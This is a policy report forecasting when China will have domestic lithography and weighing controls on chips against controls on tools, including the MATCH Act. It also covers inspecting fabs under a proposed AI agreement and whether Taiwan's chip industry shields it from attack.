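In June 2026, AI Futures Project forecast when Chinese DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips and Chinese EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips would reach large-scale commercial use. It used two methods, both guided by the history of ASML and its customers. The industry method measures how long the rest of the world took to go from starting work on a technology to commercial production, then adds that time to the year China started. The product method matches China's best machine to an old ASML machine, then adds the years ASML and its customers took to get from that machine to large-scale commercial use.

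| Milestone and method | Time it took elsewhere | Starting point in China | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry (early) | 30 years, 1988–2018 | 2002, SMEE founded | 2032 |
| DUV, industry (late) | 27 years, 1991–2018 | 2011, SMEE's first DUV machine | 2038 |
| DUV, product (early) | 8 years, 2007–2015 | 2025 prototype | 2033 |
| DUV, product (late) | 11 years, 2007–2018 | 2025 prototype | 2036 |
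| EUV, industry (early) | 23 years, 1997–2020 | 2015, national plan sets the goal | 2038 |
| EUV, industry (late) | 23 years, 1997–2020 | 2021, serious effort begins | 2044 |
| EUV, product (early) | 12 years, 2008–2020 | 2025 prototype | 2037 |
| EUV, product (late) | 14 years, 2006–2020 | 2025 prototype | 2039 |

The full range is 2032 to 2038 for DUV and 2037 to 2044 for EUV. These are starting points for a forecast, and AI Futures Project expects readers to adjust them. The spread comes only from different choices of dates within a single precedent, so the ranges aren't confidence intervals.

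The DUV dates may be too late because part of the wait in that precedent had nothing to do with lithography machines. TSMC worked through every earlier node before starting 7 nm production in 2018. SMIC already has a 7 nm process running on ASML's machines, so a Chinese toolmaker has to match a known machine for a customer that already knows how to use it.

The news about Aishengna, which came a month after the forecast, does not refute it, though some thought it did. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasted the forecast with machines that would ship the same year. The forecast was about large-scale 7 nm production, and five machines on trial do not amount to that. AI Futures Project had also allowed for such news. It knew of the Yuliangsheng prototype and of a plan to mass-produce it in 2027, and it expected the 2027 machine to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i, which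 shipped in 2009.

If Aishengna's 2026 machines match the NXT:1950i, China is a year ahead of that schedule. After the NXT:1950i, ASML took six years to ship a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC took nine to start 7 nm production. Adding those intervals to 2026 moves the estimate from 2033 to 2036 up to 2032 to 2035.

Forecasts of faster progress often describe an easier milestone. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully indigenous DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. ASML's EUV machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so even if Patel is right about EUV, China might still be a decade from using it to make chips in volume. His DUV forecast is bolder, chiefly because "fully indigenous" machines would require Aishengna to replace its Japanese components within four years.

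Chinese insiders are not much more optimistic about 7 nm. Senior academics and executives, including the heads of Naura and the memory maker YMTC, proposed a plan for stable 14 nm production and a trial 7 nm line, built with domestic equipment, by about 2030. Large-scale 7 nm production would follow in the early 2030s, near the early end of the forecast. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind.

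### Could China beat ASML's pace?

Chinese engineers know which approach to EUV lithography works. ASML tried xenon as the source of EUV light before it turned to tin, and the engineers in Shenzhen can skip that step. They can also take apart the ASML machines China owns, hire people who built them and use stolen designs. China's main chip investment fund is investing about $48 billion in its current phase, with lithography as an explicit target. Chinese suppliers have less reason than ASML's did to worry that EUV will never pay, because they know the state wants it at almost any price.

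The product method already counts some of these advantages. Under this method, China needs 12 to 14 years to reach commercial EUV, rather than the 23 the industry took, because it already has a prototype. Most of the remaining work is the kind that following a known path speeds up least. ASML and TSMC needed ten years to get from the first full prototype to 5 nm production, and they spent much of that time making the machines reliable enough to be profitable. China can avoid some of ASML's mistakes at this stage too, but its engineers still have to run the machines for long periods to find and fix what fails.

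Salvaged parts help with research but are little use for mass production, because the number of old ASML machines to strip is limited. The supply of Japanese components for Aishengna's machines is also unreliable, because Japan could stop exporting them.

Chinese lithography toolmakers also lack a customer like TSMC, because SMIC has less experience with advanced processes and with tracing their faults. Chinese fabs used to avoid domestic lithography machines. SMEE sold almost none of its 90 nm model, and a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no manufacturer had dared to use such equipment in its fabs. That has started to change, because export controls leave SMIC with fewer alternatives and, since the end of 2025, China has required fabs to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. The rise of Chinese etching and deposition tools is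 good evidence that this sort of pressure works, although those tools were not as far behind to begin with.

China could plausibly begin 7 nm production on its own immersion DUV machines a few years before the mid-2030s. To have commercial EUV before the late 2030s, it would have to be much faster than ASML at the stage ASML found hardest. Domestic DUV machines might matter for AI before they reach the forecast's milestone, because a few thousand wafers a month would be enough for all the Ascend processors that Huawei has memory for today. They would give China more 7 nm chips but not better ones. Until China has them, SMIC will keep making its advanced chips on ASML machines that it cannot replace and that need regular servicing and spare parts.

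## Is it more effective to restrict chips or the tools that make them?

The United States and its allies restrict China's access to both AI accelerators and the machines used to make them. An accelerator adds to the buyer's computing capacity once, and its contribution shrinks as it ages, whereas a lithography machine helps produce new chips every year it runs, often for more than a decade.

How much a machine adds depends on what the fab does with it. Suppose one of ASML's immersion DUV machines prints 250 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time (both assumed). A 7 nm wafer made without EUV needs 34 lithography steps. This calculation gives them all to the one machine, although older models could print the coarser layers:

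*250 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 70% ÷ 34 steps ≈ 45,000 wafers a year*

At the yield assumed earlier for Huawei's Ascend 950, each wafer provides enough working dies for 25 accelerators. That makes 1.1 million accelerators a year, or about 560,000 H100e.

For comparison, US licenses reportedly let the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent each buy up to 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 accelerators (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so each company's full allowance would add 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

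| Share of the machine's time spent on accelerators | Compute added per year | Time to match 100,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 560,000 H100e | 2 months |
| 25% | 140,000 H100e | 9 months |
| 6% | 34,000 H100e | 3 years |
| 1% | 5,600 H100e | 18 years |

The third row is closest to SMIC's position, since this year's Ascend 950s need about 6% of its advanced capacity. Even that row overstates the machine's effect, because a fab also needs etching, deposition and inspection tools, and Huawei is short of memory, not processor wafers. One more machine at SMIC would add almost nothing to Huawei's output this year. It might add more at CXMT, because DRAM fabs use immersion machines too.

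Chips also add computing power sooner than chipmaking machines do. An H200 can be running a few months after delivery, while a fab has to install and test a new machine before starting on wafers that take SMIC about eight months to finish. Chip sales are therefore the main concern for someone who expects the contest to end within two years, but the machines matter more the longer it lasts.

Controls on chip-making tools are easier to enforce than controls on chips. ASML delivers roughly 130 immersion machines a year, and each needs a specialist crew to install it, while Nvidia sells millions of accelerators that fit in ordinary freight. A seller also keeps some power over a machine after delivery because the machine needs spare parts and repairs, whereas an accelerator will usually run for years without help from Nvidia.

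### Controls since 2019

- **2019:** The Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China.
- **2020:** The US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a license, and then granted licenses for chip-making tools.
- **October 2022:** The Biden administration began a series of controls on advanced chips and tools that it updated every year.
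- **2023:** The Netherlands limited exports of some DUV machines.
- **December 2024:** Washington made its last substantial update to the tool controls, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*
- **April 2025:** The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the export limits. It reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
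- **December 2025:** President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the proceeds.
- **November 2026:** The Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access to advanced chips by restricted companies and countries.

The block on selling EUV machines to China has held for seven years, while the policy on chips has changed direction repeatedly. In early December 2026, the US government allowed sales of H200 chips to China case by case, but not sales of chips from the next generation, Blackwell.

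Few H200s have reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Yet The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes him pressing staff to speed up approvals. China also kept the number low by rationing the chips. It let in the first deliveries in August under its own import licenses, and companies had to keep most of the chips the US allowed them to buy outside the mainland. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, though it earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from weaker chips.

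China protects the market for Huawei by limiting chip imports, even while Chinese AI companies are short of compute. This counts against the argument, often made by Nvidia's defenders, that selling China good chips keeps it dependent on American suppliers.

Chinese companies have also gone around the chip rules. American officials feared that some had bought Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries and issued new guidance in June to try to close that gap, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*. Renting chips in foreign data centers was largely legal until the November rule. The administration is still divided over how much further to go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia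 chip exports* (2026).

### What toolmakers sold to China

In 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan congressional panel on competition with China, published an investigation of five toolmakers: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Together they have 80–85% of the world market for chip-making equipment. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with them in 2024, 39% of their combined revenue and 66% more than in 2022.

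Over those two years the United States was tightening its limits on accelerators. The limits slowed additions to China's stock of chips while China bought much more of the equipment that could later make them.

Differences between allies' rules explain part of this. American toolmakers need licenses to sell restricted products to companies on the Entity List, but Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could often sell to the same companies. The committee found that the foreign toolmakers' revenue from restricted Chinese companies rose substantially as American controls tightened.

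Many of the rules also name particular buyers instead of covering all of China. ASML sold more than half of its immersion DUV systems to China in 2024. The committee notes that exporters could sell some advanced models to any Chinese company outside a short list. A buyer can get around such a list by setting up a new company. Lam may have moved some sales from listed firms to newer substitute firms that the US government did not restrict until later.

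The findings are good evidence of gaps in the rules but weaker evidence about AI. The $38 billion includes servicing and tools for older nodes, which have little to do with accelerators. Between 2022 and 2024, four of the toolmakers earned 45% of their Chinese revenue from companies that are now restricted, but some of those sales happened before the restrictions. The committee did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

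It made nine recommendations. The broadest would ban selling anyone in China a tool that can process 300 mm wafers, and would also ban selling important components to Chinese toolmakers. Another would forbid any fab in the world that uses American or allied tools from also using Chinese ones.

### The MATCH Act

The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, also sponsors a narrower bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on April 2, 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill.

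The bill has two main restrictions. One bans sales of certain tools to anyone in China. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* explains that the original version named immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etching tools, but an amendment removed the etching tools. The other restriction covers a much wider range of equipment for fabs owned by five companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC. It also applies to their subsidiaries and affiliates, so they could no longer easily avoid it by setting up a new company.

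The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) also requires a license to service machines already installed in the covered fabs and sets a policy of refusing those licenses. It exempts existing foreign-owned fabs in China from the countrywide ban.

Allies would have 150 days from the bill's passage to adopt equivalent rules. The government could extend that once, by up to 90 days, for a country already taking verifiable steps. If diplomacy with a country failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on its exports under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which the United States uses to claim authority over foreign goods made with American technology. The bill sets the threshold for American content at zero, so a single American part in an ASML machine would be enough to subject it to the controls.

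As of December 5, 2026, the MATCH Act is close to becoming law. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, and Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on December 3. Congress aims for a final vote before the holiday recess, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). Two bills on chips would also be attached. One would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access, and the other would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips.

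Negotiators have softened the rule on servicing. Faisal reports that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, rather than being banned outright. The Senate text already required licenses, so the important change is presumably to the policy of refusing them. If so, the rule's effect would depend on how the administration in office applied it.

### Could Chinese fabs run without ASML's engineers?

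The bill's supporters expect the limits on servicing to have the most effect. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in Chinese fabs to calibrate machines and replace parts. American toolmakers are no longer allowed to do this in the most advanced Chinese fabs. Some experts told ChinaTalk that every tool could stop working within a year of losing this support.

That seems too pessimistic about China's engineers. Most of the people who do this work are Chinese nationals hired locally, and fabs could employ them directly if ASML left. Parts are a harder problem. The laser in a DUV machine wears out, and replacements usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply some, and unauthorized dealers sell copies of other parts. According to ChinaTalk, actually losing the lithography machines could end advanced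 chip-making in China for some years.

A partial loss of the machines' running time would affect AI less than it would affect chip production overall. If shortages of parts cut running time from 70% to 50%, SMIC would be able to process 29% fewer wafers. But Huawei could make fewer phone processors and still have all the Ascend dies it has memory for. The effect on CXMT might matter more, because Huawei needs its HBM, though CXMT could also protect HBM production for a while by making less ordinary memory.

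### Objections from Europe and China

The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington setting Dutch export rules. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" and is appealing directly to Congress (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*). If the bill passes, the government plans to ask Washington not to apply it, according to the trade minister (EconoTimes, 2026, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

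The sponsors answer that Washington has tried for years to reach agreement with its allies. American firms gave up servicing contracts expecting allies to follow, but the allies' companies kept the business. The Netherlands is also less hostile to the general policy than its statements suggest. In June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, while lobbying against the bill, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*.

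ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls would reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10%. Estimates of the servicing revenue at risk range from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, and total Chinese sales at risk could reach $9 billion, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

China calls American export rules economic coercion. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) explains that regulations China issued in April allow countermeasures against foreign laws applied outside their own countries. ASML could then face penalties in China for breaking contracts and in the United States for honoring them. China could also tighten its mineral controls again.

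### Do controls speed up China's own toolmakers?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting tool sales to China only pushes Chinese competitors to build their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his argument is plausible. If Chinese fabs can't buy abroad, some of the money they spend on foreign tools and services, which was $38 billion in 2024, will go to domestic suppliers, who will also learn from working with serious customers.

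China's ambition to build its own chipmaking tools predates the controls, though. A 2015 government roadmap set targets of domestic immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The state's main chip fund raised $52 billion in its first two rounds, in 2014 and 2019, before the American controls of 2022. The House Select Committee on the CCP suspects that Chinese toolmakers already have about as much capital as they can use, so the controls probably help them more by bringing customers than capital.

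How much this matters depends on the tool. In etching and deposition, Chinese companies are at or near the level needed for advanced chips, so a ban would mostly shift sales to them. In lithography they are many years behind. Whatever Congress's reasons, the amendment dropping cryogenic etching from the countrywide ban concentrates the ban on the tools for which China has the fewest substitutes.

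Even if a ban speeds up China's development of its own lithography machines, China may still end up with fewer machines. Suppose it could keep importing DUV machines from 2027 at its 2021–2024 average of 45 a year, and that domestic companies would match that rate in 2033 without a ban or in 2030 with one. By the end of 2032, China would have added 270 imported machines without the ban, or 135 domestic ones with it. Three years is a generous estimate of how much a ban would speed up domestic production, and the extra machines would replace only half of the lost imports.

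The United States and its allies would lose leverage. A threat to stop sales and servicing would mean little once Chinese machines were good enough, which under these assumptions would happen three years sooner. Someone who wants to save the threat for a crisis, such as one over Taiwan, might therefore prefer to keep selling. Moolenaar doubts that continued sales would keep China dependent on foreign machines, because he expects Beijing to use them to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. In the meantime, each extra machine also gives China more capacity to withstand a cutoff.

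### Monitoring or closing fabs under an agreement

Some proposals would restrict chip production everywhere, including in the United States. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement. It would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and monitor the plants that make them. A stricter agreement could close the production lines for AI chips.

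Fabs are easier to monitor than chips because there are few of them and they are nearly impossible to hide, while a truck can carry hundreds of accelerators. Inspectors could count the wafers entering a fab, check the photomasks to see which chips it was printing, and track each finished accelerator to a declared data center.

Inspections would have to be thorough. If SMIC secretly diverted 1% of the 60,000 advanced wafers a month forecast for 2026, it could make enough dies in a year for 180,000 Ascend 950s. Those would provide about 90,000 H100e of computing power, more than Huawei's whole Horinger campus has now. SMIC would also need memory and packaging, so inspectors would be more likely to notice if they checked those as well as wafers.

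Supporters of limits on fabs worry most about a country that builds up capacity while inside an agreement and then leaves. An existing line can turn a blank wafer into a finished accelerator in roughly five to seven months, but a new fab takes three to five years. A country whose fabs had kept running under inspection could expel the inspectors and start making unmonitored accelerators at once. If all countries had closed their lines instead, they would have years of warning before any country that left could produce many chips.

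A country that left the agreement with a working fab would pose a lasting danger. Suppose two countries each have 10 units of compute and retire 10% of their stock a year. One leaves the agreement with a fab that can make 5 units a year, and the other has no production. After three years, the country that left has 20.8 units and the other has 7.3. A fab that the second country started building on the first day would only then be opening, if all went well. Destroying the first country's data centers would set it back once, but its fab would keep making chips to replace the ones it lost.

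Arms control offers a partial precedent. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, a few months after starting up a reactor that could produce plutonium, and ran it while a member. It announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a plutonium bomb in October 2006.

An agreement could reduce this risk by capping each member's capacity or by spreading the production steps across countries, so that none had processor fabs, memory fabs and packaging plants all at home. It could also require a country to dismantle its lines before leaving, though a government determined to break out of the agreement would have little reason to comply.

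Closing the lines would be very expensive, because many of them also make processors for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. Engineers would still know how to restart them, and existing chips would still work. With more than 20 million H100e installed, a country could train large models for years without making another accelerator, so limits on fabs would have to come with limits on how countries use the chips they have.

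Export controls could make such an agreement harder to design. If China still depended on Dutch machines and Japanese parts, it would struggle to expand production after leaving the agreement, because its suppliers could stop deliveries. That safeguard would be lost if the controls had helped China build a complete supply chain of its own.

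## Does Taiwan's chip industry protect it from attack?

TSMC makes most of the world's AI accelerators in Taiwan, which China claims and has vowed to take, by force if necessary. The "silicon shield" is the idea that this protects Taiwan, because a war would cut the world off from its chips. Losing the chips would certainly make an attack more expensive, but it is much less clear that the expense would deter China or lead the United States to intervene.

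### From notebook computers to AI chips

The phrase "silicon shield" comes from Craig Addison, a journalist in Hong Kong. In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000), he pointed out that Taiwan had become the third-largest producer of computer hardware, after the United States and Japan. He argued that an attack would hurt American companies such as IBM, Dell and Cisco and wipe trillions of dollars off technology stocks. Addison thought China's generals might not realize this but President Jiang Zemin would, because he had trained as an engineer and served as minister of electronics.

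In that article Addison called American military action to defend Taiwan "highly probable". President George W. Bush then said that the US military would protect the island. Eight months after the article, Addison called such action "certain" in the Taipei Times (2001), where he announced a book called *Silicon Shield*.

The original "silicon shield" argument was mostly about computers. In USIP's podcast episode *‘Silicon Shield’*, the Taiwanese researcher Jeremy Chiang explains that the book behind the argument was about Taiwan's huge share of electronics manufacturing, not a technological lead. In the early 2000s, brands such as Dell, Apple and HP bought at least 95% of their notebooks from Taiwanese companies.

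President Tsai Ing-wen made the phrase popular again, and by then it referred to chips. In *Taiwan and the Fight for Democracy*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Tsai (2021) called the semiconductor industry a "silicon shield" against authoritarian attempts to disrupt global supply chains. Her claim is more cautious than Addison's because it doesn't mention invasion. A Taiwanese ministry was more cautious still, preferring to speak of Taiwan's "important position in the global supply chain" (Taipei Times, 2022).

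The idea has since spread beyond chips. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) also counts swarms of drones as part of the shield. But drones would protect Taiwan by helping to defeat an invasion, whereas the argument about chips depends on how much other countries need Taiwan's exports.

Domino Theory, a Taiwan-based magazine, splits the idea that chips protect Taiwan into two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that China holds back because it needs Taiwan's chips. The second is that the United States and others would defend Taiwan because they need the chips.

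### What a war would cost

A US-China war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, by Bloomberg Economics' estimate. That is 9.6% of world GDP, a bigger loss than the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic caused. The study also models a blockade without a war:

| Fall in GDP in the first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% (assumed) | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
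| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |

The war estimate depends on these assumptions:

- The fighting lasts a year, although the study considers a few months plausible.
- The world loses all of Taiwan's chips, which means 62% of cutting-edge logic capacity and 31% of less advanced capacity. China also stops exporting its own chips.
- Factories that use chips cut their output in proportion to the shortage. Outside China, production of advanced electronics falls by 75%.
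- The United States and China stop trading with each other, and America's allies put 50% tariffs on trade with China.
- The war damages shipping across East Asia, and financial markets panic about as much as they did when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.
- Neither side uses nuclear weapons or attacks the other's homeland.

The estimated loss depends heavily on the assumption about factories. Stockpiles would reduce the loss, but if a few missing chips halted every industry that uses them, the world would lose more than 15% of GDP.

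Much of the $10.6 trillion loss would occur even if Taiwan made no chips, because the war scenario also closes Asian ports and ends US-China trade. The blockade estimate is a better measure of the chips' value, since the chip shortage causes most of the damage in that scenario. Only China's own losses can deter it directly. Those losses are large, and in both scenarios China loses a bigger share of its economy than the United States does.

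### Does China hold back because it needs the chips?

Fear of losing Taiwan's chips can deter China from attacking only if China needs them and expects to keep getting them as long as there is peace. China must also care more about losing the chips than about what it would gain by attacking.

China still needs Taiwan's chips, but mostly for ordinary electronics. Taiwan supplied about 36% of China's chip imports, Domino Theory reported in 2024. Huawei used TSMC's dies in its AI accelerators until recently, but SMIC can now make more processor dies than Huawei has memory for.

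China has less reason than it once did to expect a future supply of Taiwan's chips. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) draws on the political scientist Dale Copeland's argument that trade discourages war only while leaders expect it to continue. American export controls have already ended most of China's legal access to TSMC's best chips. In December 2022, two months after the first broad controls, an article in the Taipei Times (2022) warned that cutting China off entirely could leave it "with nothing to lose by invading". The controls do reduce what China would lose, but the warning goes too far, since China would still lose Taiwan's ordinary chips and much of its other trade.

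Beijing is also reducing its dependence on Taiwan's chip industry. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026), Sherry Hsiao writes that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries, including TSMC. China would be unlikely to consider this if it planned to rely on TSMC as either a customer or an owner.

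Taiwan's chip industry can protect it only if China values the chips more than Taiwan itself, which is the hardest condition to meet. Every Chinese leader since Mao has made unification a central goal, and the Communist Party has tied its legitimacy to achieving it. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2023 that semiconductors would neither cause China to invade nor stop it from invading. Domino Theory interviewed experts in Taiwan, who generally agreed that China's need for chips no longer protects the island, and some thought it never had.

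Bloomberg Economics thinks an all-out attack is unlikely for now, mainly because it might fail, which would be a catastrophe for the Chinese Communist Party. Losing the chips would give Beijing another reason not to attack, but it will probably decide on other grounds.

Some analysts believe the chips make an attack more likely. The Truman Project, an American foreign policy group, calls them a possible "silicon prize", because China would gain enormous leverage over other countries if it captured the fabs intact. Pham and Scholten reply that the fabs depend on foreign suppliers such as ASML, so a conqueror couldn't run them alone. They argue that the incentives would favor invasion if TSMC needed nothing from abroad. If they are right, this dependence removes one reason to invade, but it doesn't protect Taiwan from a government that wants the island for other reasons.

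### Would other countries fight for the chips?

Other countries, above all the United States, need Taiwan's chips. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform alone relies on 150 suppliers there, according to Hsiao. This need protects Taiwan from attack only if American leaders believe that fighting would save the supply and that the supply is worth a war with a nuclear power. Chinese leaders must also expect them to believe this.

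Fighting probably would not save the chip supply. Most of TSMC's fabs are on the coastal plain facing China, many close to beaches where an invasion force might land. The cluster at its headquarters in Hsinchu is 12 km from the sea. Bloomberg Economics expects that even precise strikes on military targets might damage fabs, that cyberattacks could cut off their power and water, and that engineers might not come to work. American intervention would probably make the war longer. So the chips are a very good reason for the United States to prevent a war, but a weaker reason to join one once it has started.

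Addison compared Taiwan with Kuwait, whose oil helped persuade the United States to drive out Iraq's army in 1991. The comparison has two problems. First, Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells as they left, but crews put out the last fire within the year and the oil was still in the ground. Nobody could restore a wrecked fab that fast. Second, the world's need for Kuwait's oil didn't deter Iraq from invading. As Addison tells it, Saddam Hussein didn't expect anyone to interfere.

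During a blockade, buyers who need chips would also want shipments to resume, whoever governs Taiwan, and some might press Taipei to settle. The United States would have more reason to resist, because a settlement on Beijing's terms could give China control over the supply.

American support for Taiwan is much older than the island's chip industry. President Truman ruled out military aid to the Nationalist forces there in January 1950, but sent the Seventh Fleet to protect the island that June, when the Korean War began. Julien Oeuillet, a journalist who calls the silicon shield a myth in the Taipei Times, is therefore slightly early in dating American support to 1945. A defense treaty followed in 1954 and lasted until 1980. TSMC was founded in 1987 and was still a minor company by today's standards in 1996, when the United States sent two carrier groups to the area after Chinese missile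 tests. Addison read the carriers partly as a warning not to disrupt Taiwan's exports, but Washington had made similar shows of force in the 1950s, when there were no such exports to protect.

This shows that the United States can be committed to Taiwan without needing its chips. It is harder to tell whether the chips add to that commitment. Domino Theory counts at least 41 notifications to Congress of arms sales to Taiwan in the seven years or so after talks about an Arizona fab began in 2017, compared with 27 in the previous ten years. That is about twice as many per year. But relations with China were getting worse over the same period, which would explain the increase just as well.

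More recent evidence suggests that dependence on TSMC is not the main source of US commitment to Taiwan. The United States depends on TSMC more than ever, yet President Trump has questioned the logic of defending Taiwan and said in 2024 that it should pay for its protection.

In the 2026 book chapter *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, Roger Chifeng Liu argues that Taiwan's position gives it some leverage but not reliable protection, because economic dependence does not automatically lead to military commitments. Another risk is that people in Taiwan will rely on chips instead of weapons. David Feith, a former White House official, told a forum in Taipei that Taiwan's role in AI was irreplaceable for now but that underinvestment in defense would be concerning (Fan 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). The opposition, which controls Taiwan's legislature, has resisted higher defense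 budgets.

Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, has the opposite worry, that American dependence on Taiwan's chips will draw the United States into a war with a nuclear-armed China over something that matters little to most Americans. He writes that TSMC's investment in Arizona may come to look like "a large bribe", and he wants American leaders to rule out fighting for TSMC's fabs. His warning makes sense only if dependence does influence those leaders, so on that question he is closer to Addison than to most of Addison's critics.

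### What happened to King Cotton

The Confederacy relied on a similar theory in 1861. The American South grew about three quarters of the world's cotton, and its leaders held back exports because they believed the shortage would force Britain and France to intervene on their side in the Civil War. Many mill workers in Lancashire lost their jobs, but neither country intervened. Manufacturers had stockpiles at first, then bought more cotton from Egypt and India at a higher price. After the Emancipation Proclamation, supporting the Confederacy would also have meant openly siding with slavery.

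Ketagalan Media, which draws the comparison with Taiwan, also mentions Russian gas. Europe depended heavily on that gas in 2022 and responded by finding other suppliers.

Chips are harder to replace than cotton or gas. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to run out within weeks of a blockade, and a new fab takes three to five years to build, so buyers could not wait for another supplier as the cotton mills did. They would be under more pressure to act, but they might do so by pressing for a settlement. Taiwan also isn't withholding chips, so its customers have less reason to resent it.

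The case from the 1860s shows that dependence can cause severe hardship without bringing in allies, especially when they have strong political reasons to stay out. Taiwan's potential allies would have such reasons in a war with China. Still, one case can't show that dependence never brings in allies.

### The bargain over where the fabs go

In September 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States and Taiwan should split chip production "50-50". He reversed the shield theory, arguing that Taiwan's dominance in chips makes it harder for the United States to protect the island. CNN's John Liu, in *Taiwan says it will resist pressure from Washington*, quotes him as asking, "if you have 95%, how am I gonna get it to protect you?" Lutnick argued that with half the production at home, the United States would be able to do what it needed to do. Chung reported in the South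 China Morning Post that many people in Taiwan took this to mean that Washington would defend them only if they moved their fabs.

It was not always clear whether the US commerce secretary wanted to move half of Taiwan's chip production to the United States or to make half of the chips that Americans need there. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Must Help US to Make Half Its Chips, Commerce Chief Says* (2025) describes the second demand, which would be less drastic. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said Taiwan would not agree to a 50-50 split and that its negotiators had never promised one.

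The United States and Taiwan signed a trade agreement in January 2026. According to the US Department of Commerce's fact sheet, *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan will provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees. The United States will limit its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%. The fact sheet mentions no promise to defend Taiwan.

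The agreement also sets quotas for chips exempt from any future American tariffs. A Taiwanese company building fabs in the United States may import 2.5 times their planned capacity duty-free during construction, and 1.5 times their capacity once they are finished.

Suppose a company's American customers need 100,000 wafers a month, and it plans American fabs that can make 40,000:

*During construction: 2.5 × 40,000 = 100,000 imported*

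*After completion: 40,000 made in America + 1.5 × 40,000 imported = 100,000*

A company that plans enough capacity in the United States to make 40% of what its American customers need can supply all of them duty-free in both periods. If it planned a smaller fab, it would have to pay duty on some of its imports, so the quotas reward companies for reaching 40%. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) explains that the Trump administration also aims to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips with domestic production by the end of Trump's term.

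Taiwan and the United States describe the deal differently. In February Taiwan called moving 40% of its chip capacity "impossible". In September Lutnick said that Taiwan had agreed to make 40% of its chips in the United States, according to *Lutnick*, a report by Chen and Chi for the broadcaster TaiwanPlus. The January fact sheet contains no such commitment.

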